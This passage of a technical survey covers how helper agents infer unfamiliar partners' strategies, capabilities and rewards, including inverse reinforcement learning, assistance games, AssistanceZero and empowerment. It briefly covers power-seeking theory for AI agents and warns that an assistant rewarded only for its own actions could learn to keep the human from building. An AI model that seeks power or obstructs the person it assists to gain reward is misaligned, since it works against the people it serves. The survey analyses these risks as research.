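4. Train the ego agent on the shared reward. For each game, the program picks a cluster, draws an embedding from it and lets the decoder play as the partner. The ego agent receives the cluster's label and learns how to respond to that strategy.

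The number of clusters affects how well the agents score. In one kitchen the measure was best at 11 clusters, and agents trained with 11 scored 866, compared with 651 for a single cluster and 649 for 16.

In deployment, the agent has to find out which cluster fits its new partner. It could run the partner's behaviour through the encoder, but Li and colleagues point out that encoders can be unreliable on behaviour unlike their training data, especially a person's. TALENTS has every cluster predict the partner's next action instead, and gives more weight to the clusters that predict well. With $w_c$ for the weight of cluster $c$, $z_c$ for its embedding, $o_t$ for the current observation and $b_t$ for what the partner actually did, the update is

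$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\; p(b_t \mid z_c, o_t)^{\eta}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

$K$ is the number of clusters, and $\eta$ controls how strongly each action counts. The agent responds to the cluster with the largest weight, and none of this requires a reward.

With $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, the update is Bayes' rule. The sharing rate $\alpha$ (not a penalty here) gives every cluster back a little weight after each step, so none is ever ruled out. Suppose the partner in the two-door example takes ten steps toward room A, then turns and walks to room B. Under Bayes' rule, the helper favours room A until the partner has taken eleven steps toward B. With a sharing rate of 0.1, the helper favours room B after two steps. But its belief in room A then never rises above about 0.93, and two stray steps in a row are enough to mislead it.

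This update is a *no-regret* rule called fixed share. Regret here means the agent's total prediction loss minus that of the best sequence of clusters chosen in hindsight, where the sequence may consist of at most $m$ segments. Over $T$ steps, with a suitable sharing rate, the regret grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{T\left(m \ln K + m \ln \tfrac{T}{m}\right)},$$

apart from a constant factor. For 2,400 steps, 11 clusters and one change of strategy, this comes to about 213, or 0.09 a step. The average regret per step shrinks as the game gets longer.

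Li and colleagues infer that, with a truly new partner, the agent does no worse than the best response to the most similar strategy from training. This claim is too strong because their bound limits prediction errors, not lost points. The bound also assumes a sharing rate suited to the number of changes, about 0.0004 for one change in 2,400 steps. Li and colleagues used 0.4, which makes the agent forget most of what it has seen within a few steps. Even a perfect choice of cluster helps only if one of the clusters matches the new partner reasonably well.

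TALENTS was tested in a harder version of Overcooked, with time limits on orders and bonuses for fast delivery. The artificial partners had been trained with extra rewards or penalties for particular jobs, such as gaining 20 points or losing 30 for washing a plate. The table shows the average scores of agents that trained with 24 of these partners and were then tested with 12 others.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Trained directly with the population |
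|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

TALENTS did well in the first two kitchens, matched the simplest method in the third and did worse than it in the fourth. Li and colleagues think that generated partners in Forced Coordination are often too incompetent for the team to earn much reward, which leaves the ego agent little to learn from.

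The test partners in this comparison were generated by the same method as the training partners. When TALENTS was trained with an FCP population instead and tested with the same 12 partners, it scored lower in every kitchen, and its lead over GAMMA was clear only in the ring. In another test, the partner changed strategy halfway through the game. A version of TALENTS without weight sharing did not detect the change and scored lower from then on.

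A partner who loses 30 points for washing a plate has a slightly different goal from the team's. The evaluation counts only the team's score, so it scores games with this partner the same way as games with one who shares the team's goal but plays in a different style. An agent could still do well if it kept leaving the dirty plates to this partner.

Li and colleagues also collected data from 119 people, who each played one four-minute round with each of three kinds of agent. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either alternative. Participants also rated TALENTS higher for fluency and trust than the agent trained directly with the population. None of the training data came from people, so TALENTS succeeded with unfamiliar partners. However, Li and colleagues say that it can truly generalise only to partners who behave like those in the training data.

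### Estimating what a partner can do

An embedding of how a partner makes soup helps little when the next task is tidying a flat. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) instead describes a partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities that carry over between tasks, such as whether they can pick up objects in the bedroom. If the partner lacks a capability, the actions that depend on it have no effect.

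Their method, *CE-CM*, doesn't need a population of training partners. It works as follows:

1. Observe a whole task carried out with the partner.
2. Draw 500 possible lists of capabilities at random.
3. For each list, have a planner work out how the two agents would have done the task if the list were correct.
4. Keep the lists whose simulated run is close enough to what really happened.
5. Assume that the partner has each capability that appears in more than half of all the lists kept so far, and plan the next task accordingly.

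If 40 lists remain and 34 of them include picking things up in the kitchen, the estimated probability of that capability is 0.85. The simulations replace the exact Bayes' rule calculation, which is too hard to carry out.

In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. The partner could overrule the agent whenever their plans conflicted, and at first did so for about 75% of actions. Later, a fairly capable partner overruled less than 30% of actions, and a more restricted one less than 5%.

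In Overcooked, the agent was still wrong about roughly two of its partner's ten capabilities after five tasks. It assigned its partner fewer impossible jobs, including in kitchen-recipe combinations it hadn't seen, but with two of the three partner types it needed correcting about as often as before. Many plans in Overcooked are equally good, and knowing what a partner can do doesn't reveal which plan they will follow.

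CE-CM works less well with people, who rarely behave exactly as a planner expects. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games by 15 participants, who played under artificial restrictions such as a ban on handling vegetables. CE-CM often rejected every list of capabilities it drew. An extended version, CE-CM-Div, compares each list with up to 50 different simulated runs and keeps it if any of them is close. This cut the share of wrong capabilities from 46–75% to 27–39%.

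That is a large improvement on a poor result. A participant who can't handle lettuce, onions or tomatoes lacks three of the ten capabilities, so assuming that they can do everything would give an error of 30%, and CE-CM-Div's error for this group was 29%. The method works well with simulated partners whose planning matches its assumptions, but there is little sign yet that it works with people.

It also assumes that both agents know the goal and the reward function. Suppose a partner in the two-door example always walks to room B because it can't get through door A. A helper that knows the partner prefers room A can infer that something is stopping it, but a helper that doesn't know this will conclude that the partner prefers room B. The helper can therefore infer the partner's capability from its movements only if it already knows the partner's preference, and vice versa.

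### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Language-model agents can start working with a stranger without practising the task first, and can settle conventions by talking. When Davidson and colleagues paired OpenAI's o3 with the weaker gpt-4.1-mini in half-hidden mazes, the pair averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. A pair scores 1 for reaching the goal and less the farther away it stops.

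In one example, o3 opened by defining a coordinate system, giving the starting position and asking for the missing information. A typical opening from gpt-4.1-mini explained only the symbols on the map. When the weaker model went first, o3 partly copied its style and no longer tried to establish the whole map. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker models, but bringing o3 in later helped less. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

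General knowledge helps less when the agent has to discover a partner's abilities. *NestRL* (2026) tested a language-model agent called ProAgent. It succeeded every time with partners who didn't adapt to it, and 89% of the time with adaptive partners who all had the same capabilities. When partners' capabilities differed, its success rate fell to 33%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning with adaptive partners reached 77%.

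### Needs that users don't state

The user's goal is often what is unfamiliar to a personal assistant, and users may mention only some of what they want. *π-Bench* (2026) tests assistants on 100 tasks in which users leave some needs unstated. Completing the task and anticipating those needs were clearly different abilities, and earlier interactions with a user helped in later tasks. Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on *ProactBench*, which uses conversations where users imply needs without stating them. The models struggled to offer something useful once the task was done, and scores on six standard benchmarks barely predicted which models would manage it.

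Users' actions also reveal their needs. *Act2Intention* (2026) pairs more than 700,000 actions in 52 phone apps with 72,511 intentions. Developers can use this data to check a model's guesses against recorded intentions, which a deployed assistant can't do.

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes screenshots of a person's computer over several days. Language models turn these into short descriptions of what the person did. A model then looks for patterns and contradictions among the descriptions and suggests motives that would explain them. It repeats this across days to find motives that recur. For example, if someone keeps rewriting a chatbot's drafts, the system might infer that they want to write faster without losing their own voice.

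Nine participants rated such conclusions on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, they rated them much more revealing than the output of an earlier system that mostly reports facts and preferences (1.17 versus −0.37). They also rated them slightly less accurate (1.30 versus 1.72), but this difference could be due to chance.

Another 12 people rated actions an assistant proposed for their own tasks. Proposals based on inferred motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for proposals based only on the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. This is encouraging evidence that a model can infer something about a new user's needs from behaviour alone, but the study was small and the ratings don't measure the results of carrying out the proposals.

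The system's errors were often about what people valued. One participant spent time both cooking with friends and doing research, and the system concluded that the conflict between the two was harming him. He agreed that they competed for his time but not that this was a problem. The screenshots contained evidence of how he divided his time, but not of how much he valued each activity.

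## Inferring the partner's hidden reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a way to infer what a person values from their behaviour, assuming that people mostly do what gets them more of what they value. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward function, while the inverse problem is to find a reward function that would make the observed behaviour a good policy. A helper can then use that reward function to score actions its partner has never seen it take.

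Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The set is large and always includes the function that gives zero everywhere, because under that function every policy is equally good. They chose among these functions with a rule of thumb, picking the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Computers can find this function quickly, but the method returns only one answer and doesn't indicate how many others would have fitted.

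### A belief about rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep all the candidates and give each one a probability. They assume that the partner chooses better actions more often than worse ones:

$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}, \qquad P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R)\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

$Q^*(s,a,R)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, if the reward function is $R$. $\alpha$ measures how reliably the partner picks good actions. The partner acts at random when $\alpha = 0$ and comes closer to always choosing the best action as $\alpha$ grows. Researchers call this assumption *noisy rationality*.

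The partner in the two-door example fits the formula. It steps toward the room it wants four times as often as it steps away. If a step in the right direction is worth 1 more than a step in the wrong direction, then $e^{\alpha} = 4$ and $\alpha$ is about 1.39. A clumsier partner with half that $\alpha$, but twice the difference in reward, would choose its steps with the same probabilities.

As before, after one step toward room A, the helper believes with probability 0.8 that its partner wants room A. After three steps, this probability is $64/65$, or 0.985. If $p$ is the probability, opening door A is worth $10p$ and clearing both doorways is worth 7, so the helper should open door A once $p$ exceeds 0.7. After three steps, opening door A is worth 9.85.

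Real problems have too many candidate reward functions to list. Ramachandran and Amir's program starts from a random one, proposes a small change, and accepts or rejects it depending on how well the new function explains the partner's actions. Over many rounds, it visits reward functions roughly in proportion to their probability. In simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the average of these functions was closer to the true reward than the answer from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and policies based on the average lost less reward.

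### Why the likeliest reward can be the wrong one to act on

Suppose the helper assigns a probability of only 0.6 to the partner wanting room A, perhaps because the partner went there on three of the last five days. The most likely reward function is then "wants A". A helper that plans only for this function opens door A and expects a reward of 10, but it gets 6 on average.

The alternative is to average the two reward functions, weighted by belief, and plan for the result:

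| Helper's action | If the partner wants A | If the partner wants B | Average at belief 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open door A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Open door B | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Clear both slowly | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Planning for the average reward means clearing both doorways, which gains 1 point over acting on the likeliest reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved that planning for the average reward maximises expected return in general. A policy's return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often and how soon the policy collects it, so averaging the returns over the belief gives the same result as computing one return from the averaged rewards.

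The proof applies to a helper that has finished learning about its partner. At a belief of 0.5, a helper that plans for the average reward clears both doorways immediately and earns 7. A helper that can wait one more step earns 8, but averaging the rewards assigns no value to waiting.

### STUN: inference without retraining

Zhang and colleagues use inferred rewards to let helpers adapt while they work. Their method, *STUN* (Synergistic Teaming with UNknown agents), works as follows:

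1. Choose a family of reward functions, each described by a short list of numbers $B$, and draw many at random.
2. For each one, train stand-in partners and helpers together to maximise it. The helpers' policy $\pi(a \mid o, B)$ takes $B$ as an input alongside the observation $o$, so it learns a response to each reward function.
3. Record what the stand-in partners do, and label each recording with the reward function behind it.
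4. In deployment, compare the real partner's actions with the recordings to get a belief over $B$.
5. Feed an estimate of $B$ into the policy. When the estimate changes, the helpers' behaviour changes immediately, with no further training.

The policy resembles AdaptDQN, which also takes the partner's type as an input. The comparison in step 4 comes from Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*. They had in mind cases such as hospital records, where a new clinician has treated few patients but the notes of other clinicians record both their decisions and their goals. Earlier Bayesian methods have to work out optimal behaviour for the candidate rewards they consider. KD-BIRL looks up what agents with similar rewards did:

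$$\hat p(o,a \mid R) \propto \sum_j K\big((o,a),(o_j,a_j)\big)\,\frac{K_R(R,R_j)}{\sum_l K_R(R,R_l)}.$$

Here $(o_j, a_j, R_j)$ is one recorded observation and action with its reward function. $K$ and $K_R$ are *kernels*, functions that are largest when their two inputs are identical and shrink as the inputs move apart.

Take ten recorded steps by a partner who wanted room A, eight of them toward A, and ten by a partner who wanted room B, eight of them toward B. If the reward kernel counts only exact matches, the estimated probability that a partner who wants A steps toward A is 8/10. If it also gives half weight to recordings of the other partner, the estimate is

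$$\frac{8 + 0.5 \times 2}{10 + 0.5 \times 10} = 0.6.$$

After one real step toward A, the helper's belief is 0.6 instead of 0.8. It clears both doorways for a reward of 7, although opening door A would have been worth 8 on average. A wide kernel makes better use of scarce recordings but blurs the differences between partners.

Zhang and colleagues tested STUN in battles from the video game *StarCraft*, where helpers and partners fight on the same side. The partners' hidden reward combined the health of the surviving friendly units with the damage done to the enemy. The table gives the average hidden reward on one map for some of the 11 partners. The fixed-style helper always plays aggressively. The multi-task helper trained on many random rewards but doesn't infer which one its partner has.

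| Partner | STUN | Best fixed-style helper | Best multi-task helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Aggressive | 3.73 | 3.88 | 3.08 |
| Half conservative, half balanced | 1.98 | 0.98 | 1.13 |
| Trained with a standard algorithm (MAPPO) | 2.43 | 2.08 | 2.11 |
| All 11 partners, normalised | 98.9 | 88.7 | 77.1 |

A helper would get a normalised score of 100 if it matched the best helper in the comparison with every partner. STUN was the best helper with nine of the 11 partners, and its lead was largest with partners of mixed style. In a separate predator-and-prey game, the partners changed their reward every 20 epochs, and STUN adapted within 5 to 10 epochs.

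The result is good evidence that inferring the reward helps when the designers know its components. In StarCraft, the helpers only had to estimate the balance between caution and aggression. They could not have discovered that a partner wanted to protect one particular unit, because no reward in the family represents that. The comparison also left out behaviour-embedding methods such as LIAM. An embedding trained on the same random rewards might have done as well without explicitly estimating the reward.

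### Does STUN learn the optimal policy?

Zhang and colleagues also argue that helpers that learn from STUN's inferred rewards converge to the best policy. Their argument starts from a result in KD-BIRL that, as the recordings and observations both grow without limit, the belief concentrates on reward functions that correctly predict the partner's behaviour. They conclude that the inferred reward is *unbiased*, meaning that it equals the true reward on average.

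The conclusion doesn't follow, because the result is about predicted behaviour. Mandyam and colleagues state that the belief converges to an *equivalence class*, a set of reward functions that the data can't tell apart. For example, the two-door partner in a hurry, for whom slow clearing is worth 2 instead of 7, is in the same class as a patient one. If the helper initially considers both equally likely, its average value for slow clearing stays at 4.5 however long it watches, which is wrong for both. The error does no harm once the helper is sure of the room, because it opens the right door anyway. At a belief of 0.5, however, it guesses a door for an expected 5 points, and a patient partner gets 2 fewer points on average than from slow clearing.

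Even when behaviour does identify the reward, an estimate that becomes correct in the limit can be biased at every earlier point. Suppose the partner wants room A, so that opening door A is really worth 10. After one step, the helper's average for that door is 8 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2. The expected estimate is

$$0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 2 = 6.8.$$

After three steps it is still only 8.3. The helper in this calculation has the right model and applies Bayes' rule perfectly, so better inference wouldn't remove the bias.

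Zhang and colleagues' advice to use an average instead of the single most likely reward is still sound, since Ramachandran and Amir's proof supports it without requiring an unbiased estimate. But a policy that takes $B$ as input needs an average of the numbers in $B$, which gives the average reward only if the reward is a weighted sum of its components. STUN still performed well when Zhang and colleagues tried rewards that combine the components nonlinearly, so the mismatch may not matter much in practice, but the proof doesn't cover nonlinear rewards.

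### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Doubling every reward in a reward function doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change what a helper should do when it averages several reward functions. If the rewards of a partner who wants room A are twice as large as in the table, then at a belief of 0.6 opening door A is worth 12 and clearing both doorways is worth 11.2, so the helper should now open door A. A perfectly rational partner would walk the same way at either scale, so the helper can't infer the scale from behaviour and has to assume a common one.

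*Potential shaping* also leaves behaviour the same. It assigns every state a number $\phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Once discounted and summed along a path, these additions cancel except for the starting state's term, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. However, a reward function fitted to states and actions has the old consequences of each action built into it. If a helper opens a door, the same action leads to a different state, and two reward functions that were equivalent may no longer be.

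*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) shows that an inferred reward can reproduce an agent's behaviour and still be far from the true reward. In its search-and-rescue simulation, a medic and an explorer have to evacuate victims together, so the medic often waits for the explorer. The medic's true reward gave evacuating a weight of 0.63 and waiting a weight of 0.03. With a correct model of the explorer, the method estimated 0.25 for evacuating and 0.27 for waiting. A medic following the inferred reward behaved much like the real one, but a helper relying on it would have no reason to reduce the medic's waiting, because the inferred reward values waiting about as much as evacuating.

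The method also needs a list of guesses about what each teammate believes the other wants. The estimated weights never converged when the only guess was the opposite of the truth. The method still reproduced the behaviour well when the list left out the true reward but included a task-focused teammate and a social one.

### Partners who are not rational

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the partner is even roughly rational. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

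Someone who always walks to room A might be any of these:

- a rational person who wants room A
- a perfectly irrational person who wants room B and always does the opposite of what would get them there
- a person with no preferences, whose planner produces this walk whatever the reward
- a person who cares only about taking each step exactly as they do, and not about reaching a room

The first calls for opening door A and the second for opening door B. For the other two, the helper can open either door, as long as the person can keep walking. More data wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy.

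Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out the last two kinds. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, both kinds are close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward, as the second kind does, adds only a short piece of code.

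The reversed explanation is probably easier to dismiss than the explanations without real preferences. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves the probability, so a reversal that took ten more bits to write would be about a thousand times less probable. The explanations without real preferences may be simpler than the true one, because a realistic account has to specify how strongly each bias affects a person, which behaviour doesn't determine. Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim that these explanations are simpler with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, even with their own earlier judgements, but they leave it as a conjecture.

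Their result therefore supports adding assumptions rather than giving up. People routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes an approach between assuming perfect rationality and assuming nothing. The analyst fixes some features of the planner and estimates the rest, such as how flexible or optimistic the decision-maker is.

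Developers can also study the planner by giving people known goals and recording what they do. KD-BIRL's labelled recordings serve this purpose. The method depends on new partners turning their goals into actions the same way the recorded ones did. STUN's recordings come from trained programs, so people may not behave the same way.

### Separating altruism from self-interest

People also act on what others want. A cook who keeps passing onions to a colleague may enjoy the job or may be doing the colleague a favour. If someone who doesn't care about cooking replaces the colleague, a cook who was doing a favour should stop, while one who enjoys the job should carry on.

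Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give this idea a mathematical form. In a group of $n$ agents, agent $i$ acts on the reward

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k,$$

where $r_i$ is its own *intrinsic reward* and $\lambda_i$ its level of altruism. A level of 0 means pure self-interest, and a negative level means that the agent gains from others' losses.

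Observing each agent in two groups is provably enough to identify its altruism exactly and its intrinsic reward up to a constant, provided that the groups differ enough in how they change the consequences of its actions. If there is one more agent than the game has places, three groups in total can be enough. The proof assumes that the agents are in a noisily rational equilibrium, know one another's intrinsic rewards, and are equally altruistic toward everyone, so it does not cover anyone who is kinder to friends than to strangers.

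In a test based on Overcooked, three simulated cooks, all selfish or slightly hostile, worked in pairs. The table compares the best method with and without access to several groups, using the same total amount of data. An error of 1 corresponds to random guessing.

| Error in | One pair observed | All three pairs observed |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism level | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Intrinsic rewards | 0.225 | 0.016 |

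Villin and Dimitrakakis then used the inferred intrinsic rewards to build new partners for the cooks, and could set these partners' altruism to any level. When the rewards were inferred from all three pairs' data, the new partners helped a cook almost as much as partners that knew the true rewards. Confusing altruism with intrinsic reward can be harmful, because a helper that adopts a hostile cook's apparent reward also adopts that cook's hostility toward its colleague.

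The advantage of several groups wasn't always so large. In random three-player games, another of their methods had an altruism error of 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with four. That method assumes the agents are in exactly the kind of equilibrium that generated the data, which may explain why one group was nearly enough.

### New situations and questions

Watching a single partner in varied situations also helps. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that two sufficiently different environments can determine a noisily rational agent's reward up to a constant. A helper can also create this variety itself. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021), the learner changes its own behaviour, which changes the environment its partner acts in and can reveal more about the partner's reward. These approaches still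 assume that the partner's planner stays the same across situations, so they don't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's objection.

Partners who are still learning break that assumption, but their progress is also evidence about their reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) estimate a learner's policy at several points in time and infer the reward from how it changes. Their method assumes that the learner uses a particular update rule with a known, small learning rate, which is plausible for some programs but much less so for people.

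A helper can also ask. In the two-door example, a truthful answer lets it open the right door for 10 points, so the most it should pay for one is the difference between 10 and what it would earn without asking:

| Belief that the partner wants A | Best action without asking | Worth | Most a question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Clear both | 7 | 3 |
| 0.8 | Open door A | 8 | 2 |
| 0.985 | Open door A | 9.85 | 0.15 |

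If the partner loses 1 point when interrupted, the helper should ask only while its belief is below 0.9. Asking "Are you in a hurry?" can also reveal something the helper could never learn by watching the partner walk. But an answer is still behaviour, and the helper has to assume that people usually know what they want and say so.

An agent can infer a person's reward from corrections instead of asking questions. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever the agent's choice surprises the person, they demonstrate what they would have done. The agent tries to keep the number of surprises low.

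### Assistance games

In standard inverse reinforcement learning, the partner acts as if nobody were watching. In an *assistance game*, it can act in ways that help the helper learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game formally. The reward that the human and the helper share, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, depends on both their actions and on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. The helper starts with a prior over it and sees what the human does. The two policies have to maximise

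$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

Teaching and learning can both increase the reward under this objective, even though it doesn't mention either. Suppose the direct routes to rooms A and B begin along the same corridor. The helper can't tell from the partner's first steps which room it wants, so it clears both doorways, for a reward of 7. If the partner instead makes a small detour toward its door, which lowers the reward by 1, and the helper then opens that door, the partner ends up with 9. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) makes the same point: the human has a reason to act informatively because a better-informed robot is more useful.

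Assistance games are hard to solve. One early method treats the pair as a single planner that, at every step, chooses an instruction giving the human a move for each possible $\theta$. With five moves and ten possible values of $\theta$, there are $5^{10}$ possible instructions, or almost 10 million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the human already knows everything the robot is trying to find out. Their method also works with humans who are not perfectly rational. In the larger games it could solve, the human's best strategy included teaching, and the robot did better when it interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

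### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach up to building houses in a version of Minecraft. The human sees a blueprint, while the assistant sees only the building site and what the human does. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Each block that brings the site closer to the blueprint earns both players 1 point, and each mistake loses them 1 point.

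The program has access to the blueprint during training and can compute the reward, but the assistant's policy needs only the history of states and actions in deployment.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost it points, and much of the reward depended on what the human did. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made it slightly more active, but they warn that such an assistant could learn to keep the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

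*AssistanceZero* separates inferring the goal from choosing what to do. One neural network makes four predictions from the history: a good next action, the expected return, the human's next action, and the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and choose an action. Training adjusts the network's predictions to match the actions the search chose, the actual returns, the human's actions and the true blueprint.

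The probabilities serve the same purpose as the belief in the two-door example. Placing a block that is correct with probability $p$ has an expected immediate reward of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is positive when $p$ is above 0.5.

The next table shows the results with a simulated human on houses that were not in the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the human | Share built by the assistant |
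|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning off the search after training made no real difference, so AssistanceZero's advantage doesn't come from extra computing time during play.

The simulated human in these tests imitated recordings of real players. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human players, which directly tests the rationality assumption. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions from known blueprints, so they could study the planner with the goal known. Models trained only to maximise reward, including one that approximates noisy rationality, predicted people's actions poorly and built much too fast, completing 99% or more of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. Pure imitation predicted actions best but completed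 only 41%. A combination of imitation and planning predicted actions almost as well and completed 75%, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the final assistant.

They then tested that assistant with real people. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with the human expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After they removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

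This is the best evidence here that a helper can infer a complicated goal from a real person's behaviour. But the experimenters chose the goal, and every participant had a blueprint to follow. The assistant also trained on houses from the same collection as the test houses. People designing their own house often change their minds as they build, whereas an assistance game assumes that $\theta$ is fixed and that the human knows it from the start.

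## Keeping the partner's options open

Someone who designs a house while building it may not have a goal for a helper to infer yet, but would still benefit from a cleared site and a stock of bricks. Some methods therefore leave the partner's goal unknown and try to increase what the partner is able to do. The argument for them is short:

1. A partner can achieve a goal only by reaching a state that satisfies it, so a partner who can reach more states can usually achieve more goals.
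2. The helper doesn't know which goal the partner has.
3. The helper should therefore enlarge the set of states the partner can reach.

Suppose the partner wants to reach one particular state out of $N$, and the helper considers each equally likely to be the goal. If the partner can reach $k$ of these states, it can reach its goal with probability $k/N$. Making another state reachable without closing any off can only help. But if the helper closes off two states to open up three others, the probability rises to $(k+1)/N$, while a partner who wanted one of the two lost states is worse off. Whether the trade was good depends on how likely each goal really is, which a count of reachable states doesn't measure.

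### How far the theory supports it

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied why AI agents might seek power for themselves. Their mathematics applies to any agent, including a helper's partner. They define an agent's power in a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the best return it could get from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

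$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the return from acting optimally under reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose a partner acts optimally and the helper's initial belief about its reward is the same distribution of reward functions used to define power. Maximising the partner's power is then close to maximising its expected return, and a sensible helper would do this before it had seen the partner act.

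Each added option increases power by less than the one before. Suppose an agent can move to any of $k$ states and stay there, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Its power is the average value of the highest of the $k$ rewards, which is $k/(k+1)$. The second option adds about 0.17, and the hundredth adds about 0.0001.

Turner and colleagues also proved that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Suppose everything the agent could do after one action, the narrower one, has a counterpart after another, wider action. If a reward function makes the narrower action better, swapping the rewards between counterparts makes the wider action better. The wider action is therefore better for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the narrower one. For example, a robot crossing a room will usually do better not to break a vase there, since breaking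 it removes options and adds none.

The theorem holds for most reward functions, so it may not hold for the particular partner a helper has. It also counts every arrangement of rewards equally, although Turner and colleagues point out that some may be much more likely than others in practice. For example, someone who wants to sleep needs only one quiet room, and people with the opposite preferences are less common.

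An action that gives an agent more power isn't always more likely to be optimal, even when all the arrangements are equally likely. In a counterexample from the same paper, one action gives the agent a power of 3/4 and another gives it 2/3, yet the second is optimal with probability 2/3. The extra option matters a lot to the few agents who want it, which raises the average, but most agents would do better with the second action.

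### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a way to measure an agent's options without any reward function in 2005. *Empowerment* is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about its future state:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{b}\,\mid s)} I(\vec{b};\, s_T \mid s) = \max_{p(\vec{b}\,\mid s)}\left[H(s_T \mid s) - H(s_T \mid \vec{b}, s)\right].$$

Here $\vec{b}$ is a sequence of the agent's next $T$ actions and $s_T$ is the state it ends up in. The first entropy is large when the agent could end up in many states, and the second is large when it can't control which one. If the result of every action is certain, the second term is zero, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A person facing four open doors has 2 bits of empowerment if the doors lead to different rooms, and none if they all lead to the same room.

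The maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions, including ways the agent would never use. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that the agent does not act on the action probabilities that achieve the maximum. Empowerment depends on what someone could do, so a customer who always orders the same coffee has as much of it as one who tries everything on the menu.

### AvE: empowerment as a reward for the helper

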